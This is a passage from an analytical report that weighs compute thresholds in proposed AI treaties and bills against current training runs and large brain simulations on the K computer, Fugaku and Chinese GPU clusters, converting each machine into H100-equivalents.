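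A treaty that stopped algorithmic research would remove the reason to wait for better algorithms before starting a long training run. Sixteen H100s running for ten years would perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about what MIRI estimates was used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. A cap meant to last for decades alongside a research ban would therefore have to account for much longer runs than anyone attempts today. But chips fail, and an illegal project would have to stay hidden for ten years to produce a model that was ordinary in 2025.

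### Present training runs and the largest sites

The largest training runs of late 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fall between the last two rows of the table. About 58,000 H100s could do a run of that size in 100 days, and 16,000 could do it in a year, so a cap would have to be below 16,000 H100s to make such a run take more than a year.

Training runs in 2026 are probably larger. The computing used in the largest runs grew roughly four- to fivefold a year in the early 2020s. If that growth continued, the largest now use 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy 64,000 to 80,000 H100s for a year. A higher cap is enough to stop a larger run, so a rule meant to stop only the newest models could set its cap five times as high as one that also prevented copies of last year's models.

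Developers are planning sites far above any of these figures. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, reports that Luma AI, a little-known startup that makes image and video models, plans a cluster drawing 2 gigawatts. A large gas-fired power station produces 1 to 2 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 2 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million H100s, or 14 times the capacity that Biden's order required owners to report. On the assumptions above, these chips could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in four days. However, the cluster is far from finished. Luma's latest funding round raised $900 million, enough for about 29,000 H100s at mid-2025 prices.

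A site could also train a frontier model while staying under some of the thresholds. A new data centre just below the 20-megawatt threshold in S. 4214 could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about 13 months with H100s, or 8 months with GB200 cabinets. Existing data centres could do it sooner, since the bill would halt only new construction and expansion. This supports an objection from the ControlAI writers Leahy and Alfour. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, they oppose a ban on new data centres because dangerous AI could still be built, and they would prohibit superintelligence itself instead.

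An unlicensed site under ControlAI's own rules could do much less. With 101 H100s, it would take about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which training needs a licence, and 158 years to repeat the largest run of 2025. A cluster just below 10^18 FLOP/s, the threshold at which Keep the Future Human requires remote permission, would reach 10^25 FLOP in 116 days. That run would have to be registered with the government, but the chips would not need remote permission. The cluster would take 32 years to reach the prohibited level of 10^27 FLOP.

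Under Biden's order, a cluster just too small to report could have trained a 10^26 FLOP model in 12 days. Since the developer would still have had to report the model, the cluster rule mainly helped the government learn who could train one.

All these comparisons assume that a run takes place at one site. Training spread over several sites weakens any cap counted per site.

### How a fixed cap loosens

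The next table shows how long better algorithms would take to make each threshold ineffective if it never changed. The second column gives the largest training run that a site at the threshold could complete in a year. The remaining columns give the time until a run of that size could produce a model as capable as the one from the largest run of 2025, at two rates of algorithmic improvement. The slower rate is the threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues cite, and the faster, tenfold rate is illustrative.

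| H100-equivalents | Largest one-year run | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 101 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,010 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 101,000 | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | Already possible | Already possible |

Lowering the cap from 101 H100-equivalents to 16 gains less than two years at the slower rate and less than one at the faster. To prevent a one-year run from producing models as capable as those of 2025, a cap that began at 16,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 1,800 after two years, 200 after four and 22 after six, which is close to MIRI's limit of 16.

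Most of the proposals allow for such changes. The international agency in Keep the Future Human could lower the computation limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could show that larger systems were safe, perhaps to the standard of a mathematical proof. ControlAI would let its expert board set the thresholds. The draft treaty for a global cap requires states to meet at least once a year to review its thresholds.

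One commenter on *A Narrow Path* says the plan's main weakness is that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily stop algorithms from improving. That is true of methods that researchers can discover on a few chips. But other methods become useful only at large scale, and researchers need large experiments to test them. A cap that prevented those experiments would slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. The rates in the table come from, or are guesses about, a period when laboratories could run experiments of almost any size, so the thresholds would probably last somewhat longer than the table suggests, though nobody has measured how much longer.

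## Simulations on the K computer, 2013 to 2020

The largest brain simulations of the 2010s needed far more hardware than 16 AI chips, but much of that hardware would add little toward a limit measured in FLOP/s. One example is the K computer in Kobe, Japan, which the research institute RIKEN and the manufacturer Fujitsu developed. It began full operation in June 2012, according to RIKEN's *System Configuration of the K computer*. It had no AI chips. Programs could use 82,944 nodes, each with one eight-core general-purpose processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. Before the machine shut down in August 2019, researchers used it for four very large simulations of point neurons, which all ran hundreds or thousands of times slower than real time.

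### The 2013 simulation

Helias, Kunkel and colleagues (2012), in *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, adapted NEST, a free simulator for spiking networks, to the K computer. They put the computer's capacity at 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses if the wiring was random. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) announced that the team had simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on 82,944 processors, with about 1 petabyte of memory. Simulating one second of biological time took 40 minutes, a real-time factor of 2,400.

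The journal article, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014), calls the announcement preliminary and reports slightly larger figures: 1.86 billion neurons, 11.1 trillion synapses and 1.07 petabytes of memory. The machine took 13 minutes to build the network and 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of its activity.

The network had no anatomical structure. Four-fifths of its neurons were excitatory and one-fifth inhibitory, and each received 6,000 connections from neurons that the software picked at random from the whole network. Synapses between excitatory neurons could grow stronger or weaker depending on spike timing, but the network was given nothing to learn. RIKEN said the purpose was to test the software and the machine, not to provide new insight into the brain.

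RIKEN also described the simulated network as 1% of the brain's network. That is about right if a human brain has a quadrillion synapses, but the figure would be 11% if it has 100 trillion, the commonly used round number. Any estimate of the memory that an emulation needs has the same tenfold uncertainty.

Memory limited the size of the network. The 1.07 petabytes came to 96 bytes for each of the 11.1 trillion synapses, although a synapse that could change its strength took only 24 bytes and a fixed one 16. Most of the rest was needed to find synapses in a randomly wired network. The simulation ran on 663,552 threads, eight per node, so a neuron with 6,000 targets had less than a 1% chance of having one on any particular thread. Every thread still kept a table recording whether each neuron in the network had a target there. Each table took a third of a byte per neuron, so the eight on a node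 took about 4.9 of the 13.8 gigabytes available to the program. When a neuron did have a target on a thread, the thread also kept a list of that neuron's synapses, which nearly always had a single entry and added another 24 bytes of overhead.

Kunkel and colleagues had already cut that overhead from 136 bytes, which is largely how they fitted so many synapses into the machine. They contrast their network with an earlier one of 1.62 billion neurons, which needed less than 0.144 petabytes of memory, about a seventh as much. Its builders had chosen a modular wiring pattern that software could store compactly. An emulation could save memory this way only where the real brain's wiring followed a pattern.

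The arithmetic was trivial by comparison. Kunkel and colleagues estimate about 10 FLOP to update a neuron for one step of 0.1 milliseconds, so a biological second required:

1.86 billion neurons × 10 FLOP × 10,000 steps = 1.9 × 10^14 FLOP

At its peak speed, the K computer could have done that in a fiftieth of a second. The neurons fired 4.5 times per second on average, which caused about 50 trillion synaptic events. Even at 100 FLOP each, these events would have added less than half a second.

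The other 2,481 seconds went mostly to moving spikes and looking up synapses. Every node received every spike in the network, about 8.4 billion per second of biological time, and each of its threads checked them all against its table. A thread had targets for only about 76 million of them, so 99% of the checks found nothing.

### Sending spikes only where they have targets

In *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018) removed those tables from NEST. In their version, the node that simulates a neuron also stores the address of each of the neuron's outgoing synapses, which gives the node, the thread and the position in that thread's memory. When the neuron fires, its node copies each address into the section of an outgoing buffer reserved for the receiving node. The nodes then exchange buffers, and each thread uses the addresses to go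 directly to its synapses. Each address takes 8 bytes, but the amount of data a node stores and receives no longer grows with the size of the rest of the network.

With this design, the K computer simulated 1.51 billion neurons and 16.8 trillion synapses, and had room for a network about 20% larger. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) reported in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* that simulating one second of biological time took about 800 seconds. The new software handled about 50% more synapses in a third of the time, on the same 82,944 nodes.

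On JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer with a third of the K computer's memory, the redesign cut the time to simulate half a billion neurons from about 30 minutes to 5. Some of that gain came from running 64 threads on each node instead of 8. The old software gained little from extra threads because each one had to read through the same enormous buffer of spikes.

A test on a much smaller network gives a better measure of the prospects for real-time simulation. Good weak scaling, in which the machine grows along with the model, allows larger networks but does not make them run faster. Real time depends on strong scaling, in which more machines run the same model faster. Jordan and colleagues tested this on JUQUEEN with 1.15 million neurons and roughly 10 billion synapses, about a ten-thousandth of the number in a human brain. The simulation sped up until it was using 8,192 nodes, when it took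 16 seconds to simulate one biological second. More nodes of the same kind would not have made it faster, mainly because of the communication needed between nodes.

### A cortical sheet divided into tiles

Random wiring is the worst case for communication between nodes. In real cortex a neuron receives about half its connections from nearby cells, and the cortex is a thin, layered sheet, so a programmer can keep neighbouring neurons on the same node. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki, 2019) describes MONET, a simulator that does this by cutting the sheet into square tiles and giving each node one tile.

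Their tiles measured 1.3 millimetres a side and held 95,124 neurons and about 360 million synapses. The model had six layers and 15 types of neuron, with connection probabilities taken mainly from the motor cortex of mice. It reached 6.04 billion neurons on 63,504 nodes and, by their count, 24.5 trillion synapses, though 360 million synapses per tile would give a total nearer 23 trillion. They described the simulation as about 350 times slower than real time, while Yamaura and colleagues later gave 322 seconds for the same run.

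Keeping neighbouring neurons together reduced communication between nodes. About 47% of connections began and ended in the same tile, so their spikes stayed on the node. If the software had scattered the neurons at random over the whole K computer, the share would have been about 0.001%. A spike that crossed into a neighbouring tile had an average of 316 targets there, but the sender could transmit it only once. No connection was longer than 1.3 millimetres, so each node exchanged spikes only with the eight nodes around it.

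Each node has the same eight neighbours however large the sheet is. Each one sent and received about 85 megabytes per biological second regardless of the simulation's size, and the running time hardly changed between 576 nodes and 63,504. With random wiring, every node may have to send spikes to every other node. MONET also sent each batch of spikes while the processors were calculating the next interval, which hid part of the communication delay.

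Local wiring explains the tiled model's good weak scaling, but probably not all of its speed. Per synapse, the model needed a little over a fifth of the processor time that Jordan and colleagues' network did. But its synapses had fixed strengths, while most of those in the NEST network changed with use, and updating them takes a lot of computation. In Jordan and colleagues' largest JUQUEEN runs, exchanging spikes took only a small part of the time. Most of the time went on delivering the spikes through the synapses after the exchange. Simpler synapses may therefore have saved as much time as local wiring did.

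The activity was also unusual in that excitatory cells, about three-quarters of the network, fired at most 0.06 times per second, so nearly all the spikes came from inhibitory cells. The overall average was still about 4 spikes per second, close to that of the 2014 network. But a working cortex would have busy and quiet regions, and Igarashi and colleagues warn that this unevenness could leave some nodes waiting for others.

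By area and number of neurons, the sheet was more than a third the size of the human cortex, but it was wired like a mouse cortex and had no long-distance connections. The researchers expect that adding connections between regions would take about as much memory as the local ones already use. It would also bring back some of the long-range traffic that dividing the sheet into tiles avoids.

### A cerebellum of human size

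The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, has about 80% of the brain's neurons in 10% of its mass. Its circuitry repeats very regularly, so it is well suited to being simulated in tiles. Yamaura and colleagues used MONET to simulate 68.6 billion neurons, about as many as a human cerebellum has, on all 82,944 nodes. The network had 5.4 trillion synapses and used 0.80 petabytes of memory. Simulating one second of brain activity took 578 seconds, so a minute would have taken nearly ten hours.

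About 99% of these neurons were granule cells, which are tiny and have few connections. The cerebellum model averaged 79 synapses per neuron, compared with about 4,000 in the cortical sheet. It therefore had 37 times as many neurons as the 2014 network but only half as many synapses. Yamaura and colleagues suggest that simulating a human-scale cerebellum would accomplish 80% of a human-scale whole-brain simulation. That is true by neuron count, but the model had only about 5% of the whole brain's 100 trillion synapses.

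The simulation scaled well until the last step. From 1,024 nodes to 40,000, the running time stayed between 425 and 459 seconds. On the full machine, updating neurons and synapses took no longer than before, but communication time rose from 48 seconds to 202. The researchers suspect that the system had placed some neighbouring tiles on distant nodes, and that small differences in workload made more nodes wait. They could do only one run at that size, so the slowdown may not be typical. But if they are right about the cause, local wiring keeps communication time low only when neighbouring tiles are placed on nearby nodes.

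Of the four networks, the cerebellum model came closest to doing something a brain does. The researchers gave it signals like those that arise when the whole visual field moves and the eyes follow. Its Purkinje cells, the main output cells of the cerebellar cortex, varied their firing within the ranges that others had recorded in rabbits, monkeys, cats and mice. Unlike an animal, the model could not improve with practice, because MONET had no rule for changing synapses.

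Yamaura and colleagues mention an earlier, faster simulation that used special-purpose hardware. It modeled a cat-sized cerebellum with a billion neurons and ran in real time on 1,024 accelerator chips. Yamaura's team hoped to reach real-time speed on Fugaku, the K computer's successor.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Nodes | Seconds per biological second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, Kunkel and colleagues | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 | 2,482 |
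| Random network, Jordan and colleagues | 1.51 billion | 16.8 trillion | 82,944 | About 800 |
| Cortical sheet, Igarashi and colleagues | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 | 322 to 350 |
| Cerebellum, Yamaura and colleagues | 68.6 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 | 578 |

### The K computer in H100-equivalents

Yoshida, Hondo and colleagues (2012), in *SPARC64 VIIIfx*, give the processor's peak speed as 128 billion FLOP/s. Supercomputers of that period did most of their work with 64-bit numbers, and the figure refers to those. For the 82,944 nodes available to simulations:

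82,944 × 128 billion = 1.06 × 10^16 FLOP/s

1.06 × 10^16 ÷ 990 trillion = 10.7 H100-equivalents

By TPP, the 64-bit numbers raise the result:

0.128 trillion × 64 = 8.19 TPP per processor

82,944 × 8.19 ÷ 15,840 = 42.9 H100-equivalents

Fujitsu's *The K computer* (2012) lists 88,128 processors in the whole machine, which raises the results to 11.4 by raw FLOP/s and 45.6 by TPP. With either processor count, the K computer is below the draft treaty's limit of 16 by raw FLOP/s and well above it by TPP.

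Scher and colleagues measure a cluster's capacity by adding up the TPP of its chips, and by that measure the K computer would exceed the limit. This probably overstates the machine's value for AI, because TPP is based on the assumption that a chip handles shorter numbers faster. If the K computer's processors gained no speed from 16-bit arithmetic, the whole machine would train a model no faster than 11 H100s.

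The draft treaty's other definitions conflict on whether the K computer is covered. Fujitsu made the processors with a 45-nanometre process, which is too old for the draft's definition of advanced chips, but the draft lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster. An inspector could reasonably decide either way, although there seems to be little reason to train AI on a machine that drew 12.6 megawatts to do the work of 11 to 43 H100s.

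Other ways of comparing the K computer with H100s give far larger numbers.

| Measure | K computer | H100s needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 10.6 quadrillion | 11 |
| TPP | 679,000 | 43 |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 petabytes per second | 1,600 |
| Electricity | 12.6 megawatts | 9,000 |
| Memory capacity | 1.33 petabytes | 16,600 |

Memory capacity determined how large a network the K computer could hold, and by that measure the machine was hundreds of times larger than its TPP implies. A cluster of 43 H100s has 3.4 terabytes of memory. At the 25 bytes per synapse that Golosio and colleagues achieved on an A100, it could hold about 138 billion synapses, roughly a hundredth as many as the 2014 network had.

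The minimum of 8,750 H100s for a human brain's synapses therefore applies only if the synapses are stored in the H100s' own memory. The same 700 terabytes would have fitted in the K computer's memory. A machine rated at a few dozen H100-equivalents, or fewer with slower processors, could hold a human-sized network. It would need much more compact software than NEST, which used 96 bytes per synapse, and it would run far slower than real time. A cap in FLOP/s would only weakly limit the size of simulated networks, though it might still limit the speed of the simulations.

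A cap that counted memory would be much stricter. One version of the draft treaty's definition covers any cluster with more "accelerator memory" than 16 H100s have, which is 1,280 gigabytes. The K computer had about a thousand times that much memory, though it might not count because it served ordinary processors rather than accelerators. A simulation that stored its synapses on GPUs, at 25 bytes each, would exceed the threshold at about 51 billion synapses.

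Computing speed has also grown faster than memory. In 2013 Markus Diesmann, who led the NEST team, reasoned that if a petascale computer could represent 1% of the brain, an exascale one, a hundred times faster, could represent all of it. His reasoning holds only if memory also grows a hundredfold. According to the specifications that Igarashi and colleagues quote, each Fugaku node would have about 20 times the computing speed of a K computer node but only twice the memory and twice the network bandwidth.

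## The mouse cortex and larger networks on Fugaku

The K computer's four large simulations all used point neurons. Researchers have also used its successor, Fugaku, to simulate far fewer neurons in far more detail. In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex at the supercomputing conference SC25. It had 9 million neurons, fewer than a hundredth as many as any of the K computer's networks, and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds on most of Fugaku, which has about 50 times the K computer's performance rating.

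### How the team built the cortex

Tadashi Yamazaki's group at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo developed the simulator. The Allen Institute in Seattle supplied the biological data from the Allen Cell Types Database, which records the shapes and electrical behaviour of individual neurons, and the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which maps the pathways between brain regions. The model has 86 interconnected regions, according to the university's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

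Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the project, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. Current flows along the branches from one compartment to the next. The neurons also have 15 types of ion channel and a calcium level that changes with the current, according to a caption in the University of Electro-Communications' *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025), the Japanese version of the announcement. The equations for the channels produce the spikes, so the neurons don't need a point neuron's threshold and reset.

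The team built and ran the network in three stages.

1. The Allen Institute's Brain Modeling ToolKit applies rules for which populations of neurons connect to which others.
2. A program called bionetlite, which extends that toolkit, picks the spot on each target neuron where a synapse attaches. It picks at random, within the rules, and writes the finished network to files.
3. The simulator, Neulite, reads the files and solves the equations.

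According to its documentation, Neulite is a small C program that runs on anything from a Raspberry Pi, a card-sized hobbyist computer, to a supercomputer. The network builder depends on many software libraries, so researchers can run it on a local machine and copy only the network files and Neulite to the supercomputer.

The files record the location of every synapse, so the mouse network stores its synapses, as an emulation would have to. Anyone can use the files to rerun exactly the same network, which would help an inspector check what a declared site had been computing.

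### Little more than one neuron per core

Fugaku has 158,976 nodes. *Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* (2023), which reports another simulation on the machine, describes each node as a single processor with 48 cores for calculation, four assistant cores and 32 gigabytes of fast memory. The mouse run used 145,728 of the nodes, according to *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer simulator. The run split the work between nodes, then between threads within each node, and finally within each core, where one vector instruction can perform the same operation on eight 64-bit numbers at once.

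Dividing the network evenly gives each node about 62 neurons and 178,000 synapses, or 1.3 neurons per core. At 25 bytes per synapse, which Golosio and colleagues achieved with point neurons, the synapses would take up 4.5 megabytes of a node's 32 gigabytes. Neulite's synapses need more because each has its own changing state, but even ten times as much would leave the memory almost empty. The mouse cortex could have fitted on far fewer nodes, and was divided among so many to make the simulation faster. The K computer's networks, by contrast, used so many nodes mainly because their synapses needed the memory.

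The mouse simulation's small number of neurons also made spikes easier to exchange. Feng and colleagues say it used a collective operation called Allgather, in which every process receives the spikes of all the others. The 2014 network on the K computer did the same, and its nodes had to sort through 8.4 billion spikes per biological second. If the mouse neurons fired at the same average rate, 4.5 times per second, they would produce only about 40 million per second.

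Arkhipov called running only 32 times slower than real time "quite impressive" for such a large and complex system, and said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. Feng and colleagues credit the team with strong scaling to more than 150,000 nodes. Adding more nodes can't speed up the simulation much further. If each neuron stays on one core, some cores have two neurons and others have one, and the cores with one must wait for the cores with two. A machine with twice as many cores could give every neuron its own core, but any further speedup would require the software to split single neurons between cores.

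### Fugaku's rating

Fugaku's processor has a peak speed of 3.38 trillion FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

3.38 × 64 = 216

For the whole machine and for the part that ran the mouse cortex:

158,976 × 216 ÷ 15,840 = about 2,170 H100-equivalents

145,728 × 216 ÷ 15,840 = about 1,990 H100-equivalents

Fugaku's processors run twice as fast each time the numbers they work on halve in length, whereas the K computer's may have gained nothing from shorter numbers. Fugaku's 16-bit speed therefore gives the same figure as its TPP, and 2,170 is a fair rating of the machine for AI training.

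This is about 136 times the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored sites. If Fugaku could train a model as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, it would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in five and a half days. Training would probably take much longer in practice, but inspectors could not dismiss Fugaku as they might the K computer. The RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku has a research team for AI systems, and Python has priority among the machine's programming languages because AI researchers use it.

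The rating is a poor guide to how well a machine simulates detailed neurons. An H100 gets most of its speed from units built to multiply dense matrices, which are of little use for solving the equations of a branching neuron. Without those units, an H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit floating-point operations per second. The number of H100s needed to match Fugaku therefore depends heavily on the task.

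| Measure | Fugaku | H100s needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 34.4 million | 2,170 |
| 64-bit FLOP/s without matrix units | 537 quadrillion | 15,800 |
| Memory bandwidth | 163 petabytes per second | 48,600 |
| Memory capacity | 5.09 petabytes | 63,600 |

A cap measured in H100-equivalents would favour a machine like Fugaku over a cluster of H100s, because brain simulations can use more of Fugaku's rated capacity.

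### What the detail costs

Feng and colleagues give the mouse run's speed as an estimated 7.31 quadrillion FLOP/s. As a share of the peak speed of the nodes it used:

7.31 quadrillion ÷ (145,728 × 3.38 trillion) = 1.5%

Fugaku reaches 442 quadrillion FLOP/s, or 82% of its peak, on the benchmark used for the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which solves a large, dense system of equations. If the simulator used 32-bit numbers for most of its work, the relevant peak would be twice as high, and the simulator would reach only about 0.7% of it.

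Still, 1.5% of peak is high for a brain simulation. Even if each synaptic event had taken 100 FLOP, the 2014 network on the K computer would have used only about 0.02% of the machine's peak. Simulations of detailed neurons can use a larger share because the processor does many calculations on data it has already fetched.

If the speed and the running time describe the same run, the arithmetic per neuron follows:

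7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 32 seconds = 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per biological second

2.3 × 10^17 ÷ 9 million = 26 billion FLOP per neuron

This is far more than one would expect. A neuron with 1,000 compartments, each needing 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, would need a billion FLOP per second. The mouse neurons probably had fewer compartments, yet they needed 26 times as much. Very short time steps and the synapses, about 2,900 per neuron, might explain part of the difference. The way the team estimated the number of operations might also contribute.

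By Kunkel and colleagues' figure of 10 FLOP per step, a point neuron needs 100,000 FLOP per biological second. A detailed mouse neuron therefore needed about 260,000 times as much arithmetic. It did not need 260,000 times as much computer, however. The following figures multiply each machine's rating by its running time and divide by the number of neurons. The first is for the mouse cortex, and the second is for the sheet of cortex that Igarashi and colleagues simulated on the K computer:

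1,990 × 32 ÷ 9 million = 0.0071

33 × 350 ÷ 6.04 billion = 0.0000019

By this measure, a detailed neuron took about 3,700 times as much machine capacity as a point neuron. The comparison is rough because the mouse team spread its network thinly to gain speed, which wastes capacity, while the K computer's nodes were nearly full. But it gives some idea of how much extra capacity it takes to model a neuron's branches.

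Simulating neurons in more detail also makes computing speed, rather than memory, the first resource to run out. The memory of nine H100s could hold the mouse cortex's synapses at 25 bytes each, leaving aside the data for the compartments. Running the simulation in real time would take 230 quadrillion FLOP/s, the full rating of 236 H100s. At the efficiency measured on Fugaku, it would take 32 times the capacity of the mouse run, or about 64,000 H100-equivalents, and only if the software could spread 9 million neurons over 224 million cores. A cap on FLOP/s would therefore restrict detailed networks much more directly than networks of point neurons.

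### What the model leaves out

The Allen Institute calls the simulation a "virtual copy" of a whole mouse cortex, which is generous. It is only a simulation by the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, because its wiring follows general rules and not the connections of any particular mouse. It has neurons in compartments and a variety of cell types, two of their requirements for a minimal brain emulation. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it lacks plasticity, so its connections cannot change, and that it leaves out the effects of neuromodulators. Plasticity and neuromodulators are also among the requirements. He also said the model lacks a very detailed representation of sensory input to the cortex. He thinks the team could try approximations of all these now, but that much better models would need much more data than anyone has.

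Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* sets out the software's own limits. The neurons follow a "perisomatic" design, with the main ion channels placed around the cell body. Real neurons also have such channels along their branches, which let a branch amplify or combine signals before they reach the cell body. With few or no channels there, the model's branches mostly conduct current. The model is therefore less detailed than "hundreds of compartments" might suggest, and a version with working channels in every compartment would need still more arithmetic. The design also replaces each cell's real axon, the fibre that carries its outgoing spikes, with a simplified artificial one.

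Neulite accepts only a constant current as input, so researchers cannot feed recorded spikes from an eye or an ear into the network. It has only one type of synapse. Users also cannot specify exactly where on a neuron each synapse goes, so even someone with a complete map of a real mouse's cortex could not load it without changing the software. The documentation describes the present version as a minimal one that may gain features later. These features would not be especially hard for a programmer to add, and the missing biological data are a bigger obstacle.

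In a 2023 project on embodied simulation, other researchers connected a spiking model of several mouse brain areas, running partly on Fugaku, to a simulated mouse body on a local computer. They tested whether the model's motor commands could make the body push and pull a lever with its forelimb, and whether the separate computers could stay synchronized. An emulation that controlled a body would also have to produce working motor commands and stay synchronized with the body, in real time if the body were physical.

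### From a mouse to a monkey

The Allen Institute's long-term goal is to model whole brains, first those of mice and eventually those of humans. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons on each node, simulating one second of the brain's activity would take just under four minutes on all of Fugaku.

Arkhipov told GeekWire that simulations at the scale of a monkey brain are "now within reach". He said the results suggest that a macaque's brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the full machine. The memory figures support this. Fugaku's 5.09 petabytes would allow 848 kilobytes per neuron, and 2,900 synapses at 25 bytes each would take up only 72 kilobytes.

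Fitting the model on the machine would not make it fast. Each node would have to simulate about 37,700 neurons instead of 62, so if the time grew in proportion:

32 seconds × 37,700 ÷ 62 = about 19,500 seconds, or 5.4 hours

The real figure might be several times lower, because full nodes would spend less time waiting and many of a monkey's neurons are the tiny granule cells of the cerebellum, which have few branches and synapses. Communication could raise it again. At 4.5 spikes per second, 6 billion neurons would fire 27 billion times per biological second, more than three times as often as the 2014 network on the K computer. Sending every spike to every node would be very wasteful at that size, and the team would probably have to switch to something like the targeted method that Jordan and colleagues developed for NEST.

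A simulation of the human brain would be a tight fit in Fugaku's memory. With 86 billion neurons, the memory available per neuron falls to 59 kilobytes. Storing 100 trillion synapses at 25 bytes each would use half of the machine's memory, before counting any compartments.

Arkhipov said that building a brain model on a supercomputer does not make the model "complete or accurate", and that he was talking about whether such simulations are technically feasible. To make them biologically realistic, researchers would have to collect far more data and do far more work on the models. Yamazaki called the mouse cortex "only the first step".

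### A human-scale network of simple neurons

Fugaku has also run a network with 5,000 times as many neurons. Jun Igarashi, Yamazaki and colleagues wrote MONET, a tile-based simulator, for the K computer and later moved it to Fugaku. The RIKEN Center for Computational Science's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) lists a simulation of 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses, covering the cerebral cortex, the cerebellum and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Igarashi's group presented it at a conference in 2022. The network reproduced resting activity with rhythms like the beta and gamma waves that electrodes record in real brains.

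RIKEN calls this the world's first human-scale simulation. The heading of its account mentions 86 billion neurons, about the number in a human brain, but the simulation described there has roughly half as many neurons and about a third of the 100 trillion synapses a human brain is commonly assumed to have. The account doesn't give the number of nodes or the running time. It includes a graph in which computing time stays nearly constant as nodes are added, but RIKEN credits this result to work from 2019, when MONET was running on the K computer, so the graph is weak evidence of speed on Fugaku.

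We can guess the size of the run from its synapse count. In 2019 Igarashi and colleagues expected each node of the K computer's successor to have enough memory for two of their cortical tiles, or about 720 million synapses. At that density, 35 trillion synapses would need about 49,000 nodes, a little under a third of Fugaku, or some 660 H100-equivalents. The true number was probably higher, because the cerebellum's billions of neurons take up memory too. In the same paper, Igarashi and colleagues estimated that a full human cortex and cerebellum would need more than four times the K computer's resources, while Fugaku has 3.8 times the K computer's memory.

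The human-scale network had about 1,300 times as many synapses as the mouse cortex, but it modeled each neuron as a single point, without branches. Neither model is clearly closer to an emulation. A machine rated at about 2,000 H100-equivalents can hold a substantial part of a human-sized network of point neurons, but it runs a mouse cortex much slower than real time when the neurons have branches. If a mind depends on that detail, the necessary computer could be thousands of times larger.

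RIKEN has been open about where it hopes the work will lead. Since 2022, its researchers and the University of Electro-Communications have advised on the scientific basis of a pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka. The pavilion staged a family drama about a society that can transfer minds to robots. Its panels described a future 50 years away in which whole brain simulation and AI-based analysis of brain images produce artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person). The last stage they described was a digital copy of a human brain.

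This was a public exhibit, not a research plan. But a laboratory that advertised its simulations as a route to general intelligence would find it harder to argue that the draft treaty's research restrictions did not apply to those simulations.

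## Networks of human size on GPU clusters and exascale machines

Since 2022, two research groups in China have simulated networks of human size, with 86 billion point neurons. A European group has estimated how large a network would fit on JUPITER, a German exascale computer (one that can perform at least 10^18 FLOP/s). Only the oldest of these three projects has a published speed for a network of human size. It ran 65 times slower than real time on a cluster rated at a few hundred H100-equivalents. The other two projects concern networks of about 100 trillion synapses, on machines rated at thousands or tens of thousands of H100-equivalents.

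### The Digital Brain

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in Nature Computational Science in 2024) describes the Digital Brain, a simulation from Fudan University in Shanghai. The simulation ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. One second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired 7 times per second on average, 79 seconds at 15 times per second and 119 seconds at 30.

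Lu and colleagues put the network at 47.8 trillion synapses, but their own tables give about half as many connections. Neurons in the cortex and the structures beneath it have an average of 1,000 incoming connections each, and those in the cerebellum and brainstem have 100:

17.0 billion × 1,000 + 69.0 billion × 100 = 23.9 trillion

Each connection acts through two kinds of receptor, one fast and one slow, so the published figure probably counts every connection twice. The network is sparse with either count. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a real neuron can have up to 10,000 synapses, and say that limits on memory and communication kept them from simulating that many.

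The Digital Brain has about as many connections as the cortical sheet that Igarashi and colleagues simulated on the K computer. It ran about five times faster, partly because it advanced in steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1. After one simulated second, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% from those in a simulation with much finer steps, and the error grows with time. Lu and colleagues accept this error because they compare the model with brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds. An emulation would have to run for much longer without drifting. The model also leaves out the delays between neurons, which a step of 1 millisecond would represent only crudely.

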